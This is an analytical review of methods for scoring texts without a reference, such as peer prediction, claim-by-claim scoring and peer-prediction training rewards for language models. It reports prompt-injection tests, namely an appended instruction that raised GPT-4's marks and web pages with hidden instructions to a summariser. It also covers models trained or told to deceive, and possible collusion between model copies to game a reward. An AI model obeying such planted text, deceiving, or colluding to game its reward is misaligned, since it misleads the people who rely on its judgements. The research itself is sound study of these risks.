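The total-variation score separated good-faith work from distorted or lazy work in all ten collections of texts. GPPM and a logarithmic score similar to GEM did too, but by smaller margins. The judge separated them in nine collections when it had the source and in four when it didn't (the paper's text gives six, but its table shows four). On ICLR papers, the judge without the source preferred the bad reviews by a wide margin.

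These comparisons average over many texts, which makes the scores look more precise than they are. The researchers also measured how often, on a single item, a pair of faithful reports scored higher than a pair in which one report was distorted or lazy. Guessing would give 0.5. The total-variation score achieved 0.70 to 0.77 on translations and summaries but only 0.54 on peer reviews, where GPPM got 0.42 and the judge with the paper got 0.48. None of these scores would help an editor much in judging a single review.

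They also changed the surface of summaries of Reddit posts in four ways. The padding was a run of the letter X.

| Change to the summaries | Logarithmic score | GPPM | Total variation | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.66 | not given |
| Run of Xs added | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Case of every fifth letter switched | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
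| Borders removed, six-character codes added | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Three-character codes added throughout | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Total variation remained the most accurate in every row. Its scores still rose slightly under all four changes, so the upper bound limited the gain from manipulation but did not prevent it. The comparison with the judge is weaker evidence than it seems, because without the source the judge could hardly tell good summaries from bad ones even before the changes, and with the source, padding barely affected it. A run of Xs is also unlike what a writer would add to impress a reader.

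### A retest in 2026

Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of score on the same seven collections of reviews, summaries and answers, using newer models and more natural padding. Several of them had developed GEM, which makes the results against it more credible. The table shows how many tests failed to lower the score significantly when content was lost, and how many raised it significantly when the text was manipulated.

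| Score | Losses of content missed, out of 37 | Manipulations rewarded, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| Total variation, whole reports | 15 | 0 |
| Total variation, statement by statement | 3 | 0 |
| LLM judges (four models) | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

Both columns matter, because a score that gave every text the same mark would reward no manipulation but miss every loss. Total variation on whole reports has a perfect record against manipulation, but this may be partly because it is insensitive to changes in the text. On ICLR reviews from 2026, for example, it fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, not a significant change, when a model reversed the reviewer's verdict. A very positive review and a very negative one can both clearly be about the same paper. The version that checks each statement of the peer's review separately was just as resistant to manipulation and missed far fewer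 losses.

Five of GEM's seven failures were on the ICLR reviews. Padding did not raise its scores there, but rewording did, as did making the opinions more positive, more negative, more noncommittal or more extreme. Since opposite changes had the same effect, the likely cause is the machine rewriting they shared. The researchers suggest that their rewording, unlike the one in 2024, let the model reorganise the review, which may have made it easier to match with the peer's. Rewording raised GEM's scores by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 and 0.25 for the two most robust judges.

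GEM's scores matched human ratings less closely outside peer review. Their correlations with human ratings were 0.46 and 0.48 on two sets of student reviews, but 0.14 on news summaries and 0.11 on medical answers. The judges' correlations were higher on the last two, at 0.40 to 0.48 for news summaries and 0.21 to 0.32 for medical answers.

The researchers in all three studies fixed the manipulations in advance. None let an opponent search for text that a particular score overrates, as a determined writer or a model in training would. Robertson and Koyejo name one obvious strategy they did not test, which is to pack a report with details from the source whether or not they are useful. The data-processing inequality does not protect against this, because the writer gets the details from the item.

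### Cost and access

The choice between the scores also depends on which models an editor can use. GEM requires the probability of every token in the peer's review, which some commercial services do not provide, but a small open model is enough. When Xu and colleagues (2024) ranked 20 language models with GEM, the rankings computed with Llama's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions correlated at 0.93. The rewriting step requires a better model, as the test with Llama's cleaning showed.

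The total-variation score needs only a short answer from any model, without a rewriting step, but it also needs reviews of other papers for comparison. In the 2026 retest, each report took about five questions, one about a matched pair and four about mismatched ones. The original design compares every writer with every other writer, so the number of questions grows with the square of the number of writers, as *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out. Thirty writers required 870 comparisons per item, but three reviewers would need six.

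### The insight that no peer had

Even a perfect estimate would measure only what a review shares with other reviews. Suppose half the papers in a batch contain a subtle error, and an expert always finds it. Her peer finds only some of the errors and never reports one that isn't there. If he finds a fraction r of them, their reviews share H(r/2) − ½ H(r) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The table shows what the expert earns at 60 dollars per bit.

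| Share of errors the peer finds | Shared information | Her payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 bit | $60 |
| 50% | 0.31 bits | $19 |
| 10% | 0.05 bits | $3 |
| 0% | 0 bits | $0 |

The expert's reviews are equally useful to the editor in every row, and if the peer finds nothing, they are the editor's only source. But if careful reading still costs her 40 dollars, she would read carefully only in the first case. With a peer who finds one error in ten, the editor would have to pay about 770 dollars per bit to cover that cost. Comparing her review with those of three such peers would help a little, raising the shared information to 0.15 bits.

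The same problem affects GRE-bench, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues (2024) built on GEM. It ranks language models by how well their reviews of ICLR papers predict human reviews. Conferences publish new papers and reviews every year, so developers cannot have trained on all the answers. Larger models generally beat smaller ones in the same family, which suggests the scores reflect some real ability.

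Several models scored higher than the average human reviewer under GEM, and also when the score discounted the abstract. But human reviewers scored highest when it also discounted the strengths and weaknesses stated by the papers' own authors. The researchers think models repeat these points while human reviewers leave them out to save time. Under plain GEM, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 17.3 against 19.3. The score cannot show whether DeepSeek-R1's reviews were worse than the human ones or only different, as was the case for GPT-4's reviews in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

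The choice of peers matters just as much. In Robertson and Koyejo's test on ICLR papers, nearly all the peers were GPT-4o-mini under different instructions. Human reviews scored 0.82, while reviews that GPT-4o-mini wrote from deliberately brief notes scored 0.89. Robertson and Koyejo accept that their score measures information shared with peers, not correctness, and advise using it alongside expert judgment.

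Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing texts with richer references, such as the combined view of an expert panel. In the example, this would move the expert towards the first row of the table, but experts who can find the error are scarce, and each would have to read the paper. It might take less work for an editor to pick out the claims that no peer made and have a trusted reader check only those. Checking a claimed error in a named lemma would take minutes, but checking a vague complaint about the theory would take much longer.

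## Text scored claim by claim

An editor can also score a whole text claim by claim. A language model classifies the text as agreeing with, disagreeing with or not addressing each claim on a list, and a formula scores these positions. The wording then affects the score only if it changes the model's classifications.

Suppose a student reviews a classmate's proof by induction and writes, "The base case is missing. The induction step is correct." The instructor has checked every submission to this assignment for three possible faults.

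| Possible fault | Submissions with the fault | Student's position | Instructor's finding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case missing | 20% | Reports it | Present | 1 |
| Gap in the induction step | 50% | Denies it | Absent | 1 |
| Unclear notation | 40% | Says nothing | Absent | 0.84 |

These invented figures use the quadratic rule, 1 − (r − θ)². Here θ is 1 if the instructor finds the fault and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 if the student reports the fault and 0 if she denies it. If she says nothing, r is the share of submissions with the fault, because that is the best estimate for someone who has not looked.

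If the student pads the review to a full page with an introduction, a description of the exercise and a summary, her positions stay the same, so her score does too. To change her score, she has to say something about the notation. If she has not looked at it, she averages 0.76 points by staying silent, 0.40 by complaining about it and 0.60 by praising it. Complaining has a higher expected score than silence only if she is more than 70 per cent sure that the instructor will agree.

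### How ElicitationGPT scores student reviews

Wu and Hartline built ElicitationGPT for classes in which students review each other's homework and the instructor would otherwise have to mark every review. It works in six steps.

1. The instructor reviews several submissions to the same assignment, and GPT-4 summarises each of his reviews as a list of strengths and weaknesses.
2. GPT-4 groups these into topics, such as the proof or the clarity of the writing, and extracts specific points within each topic.
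3. It codes each instructor review as positive or negative on each point. Silence counts as positive, since an instructor would normally mention a fault.
4. The program counts how often each point is positive across the submissions. This share is the *base rate*.
5. GPT-4 codes the student's review in the same way, except that silence now means "I don't know" and stands for the base rate.
6. A proper scoring rule compares the student's positions with the instructor's.

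Wu and Hartline use a *V-shaped* rule for single points. It is designed to give students the strongest incentive to find out the answer. The table shows the scores for a fault that 20 per cent of submissions have.

| Student's position | Score if the fault is present | Score if it is absent | Average for a student who has not looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Denies the fault | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
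| Says nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The table corrects a definition in the paper that swaps the two scores for wrong positions. With the scores as printed, a student could gain by denying every rare fault without looking.)

A student who knows the answer averages 0.7, so looking gains her 0.2 points, compared with 0.16 under the quadratic rule. The drawback is that bluffing does not lower the average score, whereas under the quadratic rule it does.

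The simplest way to combine the points is to average them. Wu and Hartline also tried scoring only one point in each topic, the one on which the student's position implies the highest expected score. This strengthens the incentive but makes the score noisier. With either method, the program can ignore all but the two topics with the most points, to exclude signals that take little effort to obtain, such as the clarity of the writing. But the number of points is only a rough guide to difficulty, because an instructor may make many different remarks about an easy topic such as layout.

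Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is the best strategy if GPT-4 interprets every text correctly and students know either the answer to a point or only its base rate. They also prove a weaker result that holds even when GPT-4 misinterprets texts. A student who has not opened the homework cannot expect a higher score than "I don't know" would earn, whatever she writes, because the positions GPT-4 extracts from her text have no connection with the particular submission and so on average score no better than the base rates would.

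Direct marking by GPT-4 has no such protection. Wu and Hartline ended each student review with an instruction to give it a slightly higher mark. This raised the marks by 0.10 to 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt included a warning about malicious text.

To compare the scores with instructors' marks, they averaged each student's scores over the term and ranked the students. The table gives the rank correlations for the version of ElicitationGPT that averages all points in the two largest topics.

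| Class | Students | ElicitationGPT and instructor's marks | Direct GPT-4 marks and instructor's marks | ElicitationGPT and course grades | Instructor's marks and course grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Algorithms 2 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Mechanism design | 12 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

GPT-4's direct marks agreed with the instructor's better than ElicitationGPT's scores did in the two undergraduate classes, but worse in the graduate class on mechanism design. ElicitationGPT's scores predicted students' overall grades better than the instructor's marks for their reviews did, which Wu and Hartline take as a sign that the scores are less noisy. However, with so few students, chance could easily produce differences of 0.1 or 0.15.

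This version was also the most consistent of the four tested. Averaging all the points without dropping any topics gave a correlation of only 0.32 with the instructor's marks in the second algorithms class. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the correlations in the two algorithms classes fell to 0.18 and 0.11, mainly because GPT-3.5 summarised the instructor's reviews badly.

The method needs the instructor's reviews for ground truth and base rates, so it suits a course in which the instructor checks some submissions to each assignment. A journal editor would need a trusted expert's review of the same paper and base rates from similar papers, which are hard to find when every paper proves something different.

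### Fitting the scores to an instructor's marks

A proper scoring rule can still rank reviews in an order that no instructor would accept, for example by giving a typo as much weight as a broken proof. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, kept ElicitationGPT's way of coding reviews but replaced the fixed V-shaped rule. For each point, a computer chooses six scores, one for each combination of the student's three possible positions and the two possible truths. It brings the total as close as it can to the marks that the instructor gave, subject to two conditions:

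- whatever the truth is, stating it earns at least as much as any other position;
- for a student who knows only the base rate, silence earns at least as much, on average, as taking a side.

On 516 reviews from the two algorithms classes, the fitted scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's marks, compared with 0.29 for the average V-shaped score. These correlations are for single reviews, not students' averages over a term. In one assignment, the fitted scores depended heavily on points about correctness and hardly at all on points about clarity. They can therefore replace the topic filter with evidence about what the instructor values.

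Lu and colleagues (2025) also fitted scores to an LLM judge's marks, with a correlation of 0.71. The fitted rule does not use a review's length, so any bias the judge has towards padding cannot carry over directly. A bias towards reviews that take many positions could carry over, but the second condition prevents reviewers from gaining by bluffing.

The high correlations may be partly due to overfitting. An assignment had about 23 marked reviews on average, while a list of ten points requires choosing 60 scores. The two conditions limit the choice, but the rule could still fit noise in the data, and the main text does not state whether the correlations were calculated on reviews left out of the fitting.

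### Scoring sources without a reference

A search engine that summarises web pages has no instructor to compare them with. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes a method for this case, called Truthful Text Summarization. The method doesn't pay websites, but their owners want to be visible, and only websites with a high enough score appear in the summary.

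1. The program divides the sources at random into two groups. A language model writes a draft summary of each group and splits it into single claims.
2. The claims from one group's draft serve to score the sources in the other group. For each claim, the model codes every source as supporting it, contradicting it or not mentioning it.
3. The program scores each source by *multi-task peer prediction*, which compares sources on several claims at once.
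4. It removes the sources that score below a cut-off, and the model writes the final summary from the rest.

The score in step 3 builds on work by Dasgupta and Ghosh and on a scheme by Shnayder and colleagues that deducts chance agreement. A source gains a point if a peer takes the same position on a claim. To estimate chance agreement, the program picks two other claims and subtracts a point if the source's position on one matches the peer's position on the other.

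The deduction separates pages whose authors checked the claims from pages that contradict every claim. In the following example, half the claims on a long list are true, and every source either supports or contradicts each one.

| Pair of sources | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement across different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checked every claim | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Both contradict everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
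| One checked, one contradicts everything | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues show that the expected score of source i against peer j is

2π(1 − π) · αᵢαⱼ · ηᵢηⱼ,

if peer j behaves the same way on every claim. Here π is the share of claims that are true, and α is the share on which a source takes a position. The last quantity, η, is the rate at which it supports true claims minus the rate at which it supports false ones. A source that supports 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones has an η of 0.8. As long as the peers are informative on average, an author gets the highest expected score by reporting what she found, because any lie lowers η.

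Guessing does not help the author either. Suppose she knows the truth about 40 per cent of the claims. If she stays silent on the others, α is 0.4 and η is 1. If she guesses, α rises to 1 and η falls to 0.4, so their product is still 0.4. But an author who covers more claims accurately scores higher, which puts short pages at a disadvantage.

The researchers prove that, as the number of claims grows, an honest source becomes almost certain to pass a suitable cut-off and an uninformative one almost certain to fail. They say a moderately large number of claims is enough. But with K claims and the cut-off of 0.06 that they use in most experiments, their bound on an uninformative source's chance of passing is exp(−2K × 0.06² / 9), which falls to 5 per cent only at about 3,700 claims. Such bounds are cautious, and the method may need far fewer claims in practice.

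### Tests with planted falsehoods

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on more than a thousand questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and ClashEval. For each question, a Gemini model wrote seven sources: four faithful paraphrases of a reference text, one accurate but very brief answer, one deceptive page, and one page with a false answer and hidden instructions to the summarising model.

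| Result | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Correct answers, summary of majority claims | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Correct answers, Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |
| Average score, faithful paraphrases | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Average score, brief accurate source | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| Average score, source with hidden instructions | 0.033 | 0.021 |
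| Average score, deceptive source | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The summaries improved greatly, but the brief accurate source averaged below the 0.06 cut-off in both collections. Its author would gain by covering more of the topic, but not by padding the text.

Another test added four sources that contradicted every claim and outnumbered the truthful ones. The added sources scored 0.93 or more when the score was based on agreement with the majority, and only 9.5 per cent of the resulting summaries were correct. They scored almost zero with multi-task peer prediction, and 74.2 per cent of the summaries were correct. However, the truthful sources averaged only 0.03 with this method, and the cut-off for this test was 0.01. A search engine would therefore have to adjust the cut-off to the sources it finds.

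In the main experiment, most sources told the same true story, which made the task easier. Four copies of one detailed lie would also score well, because they would support some claims and contradict others, as honest sources do. The theory excludes this case by assuming that sources make their errors independently. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates and giving reputable sources more weight. They accept that if ten sources agree and an eleventh contradicts them, the positions alone give no reason to believe the eleventh.

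They also tried the method on 43 questions with real web pages, adding hidden instructions to one inaccurate page per question. Correct answers rose from 46.3 to 65.9 per cent. The pages with hidden instructions scored 0.021, clearly lower than the others. But the deceptive pages averaged 0.047, only slightly below the truthful ones, at 0.049 to 0.065.

### What a list of claims leaves out

Splitting a text into claims can lose information but cannot add any, by the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that splitting can still improve an estimate, because language models judge single facts more reliably than long passages. This fits their retest, in which total variation missed far fewer losses of content when they applied it statement by statement. That version also subtracts the support a text gives to statements from an unrelated review, so stock phrases that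 would support either review do not raise the score.

Mistakes in splitting the text into points change how much weight each criticism gets. If the model turns one criticism into three points, that criticism counts three times. Wu and Hartline found that repeated topics added noise to their scores.

The model's reading mistakes can also change the incentives. Lu and colleagues (2025) cite a theorem that honesty remains the best strategy as long as the model misreads each position less than half the time. This holds for the V-shaped rule. If a student reports a real fault and the model misreads her report as a denial four times in ten, she still averages 0.6 points, against 0.5 for silence. But under the quadratic rule, silence about a fault that half the submissions have would earn 0.75, so she would do better to say nothing.

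A list of positions also leaves out the reasons for them. "The induction step divides by n − 1, which is zero when n is 1" and "the induction step is wrong" may both become a negative position on the same point, but the classmate can learn what to repair only from the first. Fitted scores can restore some of the emphasis by giving more weight to serious faults, but they can't restore the reasoning.

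Scoring text claim by claim also discards doubt, since a reviewer who is 70 per cent sure about Lemma 3 has to be counted as agreeing, disagreeing or silent. This mattered little in the peer-grading data, where Lu and colleagues (2025) observed that students either took a clear position or said nothing.

A correct criticism that nobody else made is not on the list. Truthful Text Summarization can still include it in the summary if its source passes the cut-off, but the criticism does not help the source pass.

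### Reports that influence their own evaluator

ElicitationGPT and Truthful Text Summarization draw the list of claims from other people's texts, so a writer can't raise her score by adding claims that are easy to get right. Suppose the list has four claims, each with a base rate of one half, and a reviewer has checked two of them. Under the V-shaped rule she averages 0.75. If the program also scored claims from her own review, she could add twelve that anyone could check from the first page and raise her average to 0.94.

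Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, turns this precaution into a general principle called *settlement factorization*. An adviser may influence a decision but should not influence the verdict that determines his own pay. In one example, a client asks several providers for plans to move a computer system. If a single language model reads the plans, chooses a provider, judges the work and sets the payment, a persuasive plan may also sway its judgement of the work. Della Penna would let the plan influence the choice of provider, but tie the payment to outside evidence such as hidden tests or a later audit.

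A real system may not separate the two completely. Della Penna measures the remaining influence, or *leakage*, by the total variation distance ε. This is how far an adviser's report can shift the probabilities of the verdict on it, once the decision is fixed. Honest advice remains the best strategy if

γ > D + 2Lε,

where γ is the amount by which honest advice would out-earn any other without leakage, D is the adviser's own stake in the decision, and L is the largest difference that the verdict can make to his pay. Half of the term 2Lε comes from manipulating the verdict, and half from telling a biased evaluator what it favours.

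Suppose the verdict can change the payment by 1,000 dollars, honesty has a lead of 150 dollars, and the adviser's stake in the decision is 50 dollars. The condition holds if his report can shift the chance of a good verdict by less than 5 percentage points. Doubling all payments would double both honesty's lead and the verdict's effect on the payment, so it would raise this limit only to 6.25 points, and no payment could raise it above 7.5. Higher pay can therefore outweigh the adviser's stake but cannot make up for an evaluator that he can influence too easily. Della Penna recommends using an independent reference to settle a random share of cases, which reduces the average leakage in proportion to that share.

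The instruction that raised GPT-4's direct marks is an example of leakage. ElicitationGPT blocks this route, because GPT-4 codes the instructor's reviews before it receives the student's. Truthful Text Summarization leaves another route open, because two websites with the same owner may land in opposite groups and can then supply claims that favour each other. Della Penna's argument is theoretical, and it does not cover this kind of collusion, peers who make the same mistakes, or evaluators who judge badly on their own.

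## Peer prediction as a training reward for language models

Developers can also use a score for written reports to train the model that writes them. Training tests the score harder than most reviewers would, because it reinforces any kind of answer that scores well, including kinds no reviewer would think to try. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, 2026) trained a language model on a peer-prediction score. They wanted a way to supervise models whose answers are too difficult for any available person or model to check.

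### One round of scoring

Several language models, the *participants*, answer the same question. The method then works through pairs of answers, and each round involves three roles.

- The *source* is the participant whose answer receives the score.
- The *target* is a participant whose answer serves as the test.
- The *expert* is a separate model that estimates the probability of the target's exact answer, once with the source's answer in its prompt and once without.

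The source's score for the round is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

This is GEM's formula, with other models as the peers. There is no rewriting step, but the expert's prompt includes the target's answers to three earlier questions, so the expert can learn the target's habits beforehand. Experts can also receive their own score under a proper scoring rule. Qiu and colleagues did not need this score in their experiments, because weak models worked well as experts and other evidence suggests that such models tend not to deceive.

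Their example is a question about when a rule of evidence does not apply in court. One participant, Eve, answers with a story about a mind-reading specialist. Her answer lowers the log-probability that the expert gives another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so she loses 16.4 points. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, her answer made that exact text about 13 million times less likely.

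| Source | Points for predicting the other two answers | Points for predicting its own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 19.0 | 15.9 | 34.9 |
| Grace | 9.5 | 24.3 | 33.8 |
| Eve | −21.4 | 4.7 | −16.7 |

Eve comes last, although nobody told the expert the right answer. The totals also include terms for how well each answer predicts itself, which is an odd thing to reward. Without these terms, the order stays the same, but Ruth leads Grace by 19.0 to 9.5 instead of by about one point.

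### Restoring a model trained to deceive

The main experiment started with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that answered 50.8 per cent of the test questions correctly.

1. The researchers trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy.
2. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered questions as participants, one of them under instructions to deceive. SmolLM, a tiny model with 0.135 billion parameters, was the only expert.
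3. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, which gave 120,000 pairs.
4. They trained the deceptive model on these pairs by *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model.

| Length of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps on the pairs | Share of the loss recovered |
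|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues say this recovered most of the lost accuracy, which slightly overstates a recovery of 50 to 60 per cent. For comparison, they built pairs from an LLM judge's ratings. These pairs recovered less of it, whether the judge was SmolLM or a Mistral model about fifty times its size.

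The experiment is an easier test than it sounds, because one participant in four lied on every question. Many of the low-scoring answers were probably its lies, so the training mainly had to teach the model to stop writing like that participant. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The training therefore restored knowledge the model already had, and there is no sign that it added any.

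The researchers conclude that the score is robust against optimisation pressure, but the experiment applied little of it. They scored a fixed set of answers before training began and never scored new answers from the model, so it could not discover text that the expert overrates.

### Why a weaker expert can do better

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. All participants in an experiment were copies of the same model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. The researchers instructed some of them to give a false but very convincing answer, then removed any admission that the answer was false. The experts and judges had between 0.135 and 7 billion parameters.

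For each scoring method, the researchers used a regression to predict from the scores whether a participant was honest. They measured its error by the negative logarithmic score, so lower is better. Guessing gives an error of 0.69 if half the participants are honest.

When the participants were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, predictions based on the judge's ratings were worse than guessing. Peer prediction improved as the gap in size grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. However, the judges were a weak baseline. One judge with 0.36 billion parameters gave both honest and deceptive answers an average of more than 9 out of 10 in every subject.

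The researchers compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the answer alone hardly needs the informant. If a strong expert already gives the target's answer a probability of 90 per cent, an honest source might raise this to 95 per cent and a deceptive one might lower it to 85. The honest source then scores only 0.11 points more than the deceptive one. If a weak expert starts at 25 per cent, an honest source might raise this to 60 per cent and a deceptive one might lower it to 10, and the difference is 1.79 points.

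The explanation assumes that the target is honest. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers scored higher until three participants were deceptive, when the results were mixed. Even then, a participant lowered its own score on average by switching from honest to deceptive answers while the others stayed the same.

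Following an instruction to lie is also a crude form of deception. The researchers therefore added the model from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which had become misleading through ordinary training on human preferences. Weaker experts were again better at identifying it.

### From exam questions to open-ended text

All these results come from 37,079 questions with known answers, covering 85 subjects and taken from existing tests of mathematics, science, law, medicine, history and reading comprehension. The researchers kept the answers out of the scoring and used them only to measure accuracy. They also turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, so participants had to write out their reasoning.

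The texts were therefore free-form, but each question had a correct answer that honest participants would tend to agree on. Two good reviews of the same paper may have much less in common.

The results varied by subject even within the exam questions. Qiu and colleagues compared the average scores of three Llama models in each subject with their accuracy.

| Subjects | Correlation between score and accuracy |
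|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 0.66 |
| Mathematics only | 0.80 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The last two rows are probably based on few subjects, so the exact values are unreliable. But the pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants to train models to write reviews or essays, which have more in common with the humanities than with algebra. Robertson and Koyejo's tests are also discouraging, because scores of a similar kind barely distinguished a faithful peer review from a lazy one.

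### Whether length pays

The formula has no term for the length of the source's answer. Padding gives the expert no new information about the target's answer, so in theory it does not raise the reward.

The length of the target's answer does affect the score, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens and the formula does not divide by their number. If a source's answer raises the log-probability of each token by 0.05 on average, it earns 5 points when the target's answer has 100 tokens and 20 when it has 400. Long answers have more influence on everyone else's scores. The training pairs compare answers to the same question, which removes most of the problem because those answers are scored against nearly the same targets.

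The terms for predicting one's own answer are a greater risk. If an expert copied the source's answer perfectly, it would give that answer a probability of 1, and the term would equal −log P(own answer). This value grows with every added word, and fastest with unusual words. An answer with a log-probability of −309 could earn up to 309 points this way. In the courtroom example these terms were only 4.7 to 24.3, so the expert was copying very little, but a more capable expert might copy more. The proofs and a variant of the algorithm in the paper's appendix leave these terms out.

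Qiu and colleagues report that a typical answer is 300 to 1,000 words long, but they also report a limit of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. If the limit applied throughout, no answer could have been much longer than that. Accuracy after training also does not show whether the model's answers grew longer.

### What the theorems assume

The first theorem assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Each participant has a private answer and can report it or change it. The proof has three steps.

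1. If everyone is honest, the source's expected score against each target is the mutual information between their private answers.
2. If only the source changes its report, the expert's predictions get worse on average, so the source's expected score cannot rise.
3. In any other equilibrium the reports are altered versions of the private answers. By the data-processing inequality, they cannot share more information than the private answers do.

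Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, though another may give an equal one. For example, participants would receive the same reward if they all reported the opposite of what they believed and the expert knew it.

Honesty here only means that a participant reports its own answer, even if that answer is wrong. The theorem also assumes that each participant has a single private answer, so it does not cover the case that worried Gao and colleagues, in which participants can choose between a careful judgment and an easily obtained signal that they all share.

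Real models have different training data, so they don't have the same prior. The second theorem replaces this assumption with a large pool, in which the priors of participants and experts are independent draws from one population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

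(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) · log[ (I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ ].

Here I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can predict another's, L₀ limits how far two priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. Suppose that a question has four options and nobody ever gives an option less than a 1 per cent chance. I₀ and L₀ are then at most about 4.6 each. With δ at 5 per cent and ε at 0.5, which is generous when the highest possible expected score is 1.39, the formula asks for more than 1,300 participants and as many experts. (The proof divides by ε² where the theorem divides by ε, which would roughly double these numbers.)

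Free text requires many more participants. If an answer can be any string of 1,024 characters, the same calculation gives about 1.5 million, even if I₀ and L₀ stay as small as before. That bound may be far too high, but the theorem still does not explain the training experiment's success, because the experiment used four copies of one model and a single expert from another developer, which are not independent draws from one population.

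### What an equilibrium promises about training

Under the first theorem, when all participants are honest, none can gain by changing only its own answers, but training may change several participants at once. If they are copies of the model in training, each update changes all of them, and they could move together towards a code or a shared evasion that earns just as high a reward. This could not happen in the experiment because the participants' answers were fixed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone, and that collusion needs further research.

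Training may also fail to reach a truthful equilibrium even when one exists. In the tests where two of the four participants were deceptive and the larger expert was used, deceptive answers scored higher, so training on pairs built from those scores would have taught a model to deceive. Feng, Yu and Chen point out in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that the usual results on truthful equilibria assume participants who reason as Bayesians, whereas a model in training adjusts its answers by trial and error.

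### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a second design, called Peer Elicitation Games. One model generates answers, and several others, the *discriminators*, only label each answer as correct or incorrect. The generator earns a reward when its answer matches the majority's label. The discriminators earn rewards based on how their labels compare with each other's.

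To calculate these, the method splits a batch of answers into two halves. For each half and each pair of discriminators, it counts how often they gave each combination of labels and enters the counts in a two-by-two table M. The payment for the pair is

det(M₁) · det(M₂),

where the determinant, det, is the product of the two counts of agreement minus the product of the two counts of disagreement. Suppose each half contains two correct and two incorrect answers.

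- If both discriminators label everything correctly, each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, and the payment is 16.
- If one of them calls every answer correct, both determinants are zero, and so is the payment.
- If one of them reverses every label, each determinant is −4, and the payment is again 16.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest labels give a discriminator the highest expected reward whatever the others do, although reversed labels can earn as much, as the last case shows. They also prove that repeated updates lead to a truthful equilibrium, but they consider only behaviour close to a reference policy, such as truthful reporting, so the result describes how models that start out nearly honest remain so. They report accuracy gains of more than 10 per cent over existing methods on ARC, MMLU and GPQA, which are again tests with known answers.

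### Errors that models share

Both designs can reward an error that models share. Suppose four models answer a question with four options. Three have the same misconception and choose B, while the fourth correctly chooses C. The expert starts by giving each option a 25 per cent chance of being a model's answer. After seeing one model's answer, it gives a 70 per cent chance to another model choosing the same option and a 10 per cent chance to each of the other options.

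- Each model that chose B earns 2 ln(0.7/0.25) + ln(0.1/0.25) = 1.14 points.
- The model that chose C earns 3 ln(0.1/0.25) = −2.75 points.

The correct answer gets the lowest score, so it would become the worse answer in a training pair.

Suppose a peer in Peer Elicitation Games mistakes one incorrect answer in each half for a correct one. A discriminator that makes the same mistakes earns a reward of 9, while one that labels everything correctly earns 4. The proof of honesty does not rule this out, because it assumes a discriminator cannot predict its peers' mistakes.

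Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed participant can often guess where others will make mistakes. Their slides give the example of a circle that rolls once around another with three times its radius. Most people say it rotates three times, but the answer is four, and even the people who set the question for the SAT in 1982 got it wrong. A participant who knows the answer is four can easily predict that others will say three. But in the training method, the expert who predicts others' answers sees only that participant's answer. This would help the expert predict "three" only if the participant explained the trap or the expert already knew about it.

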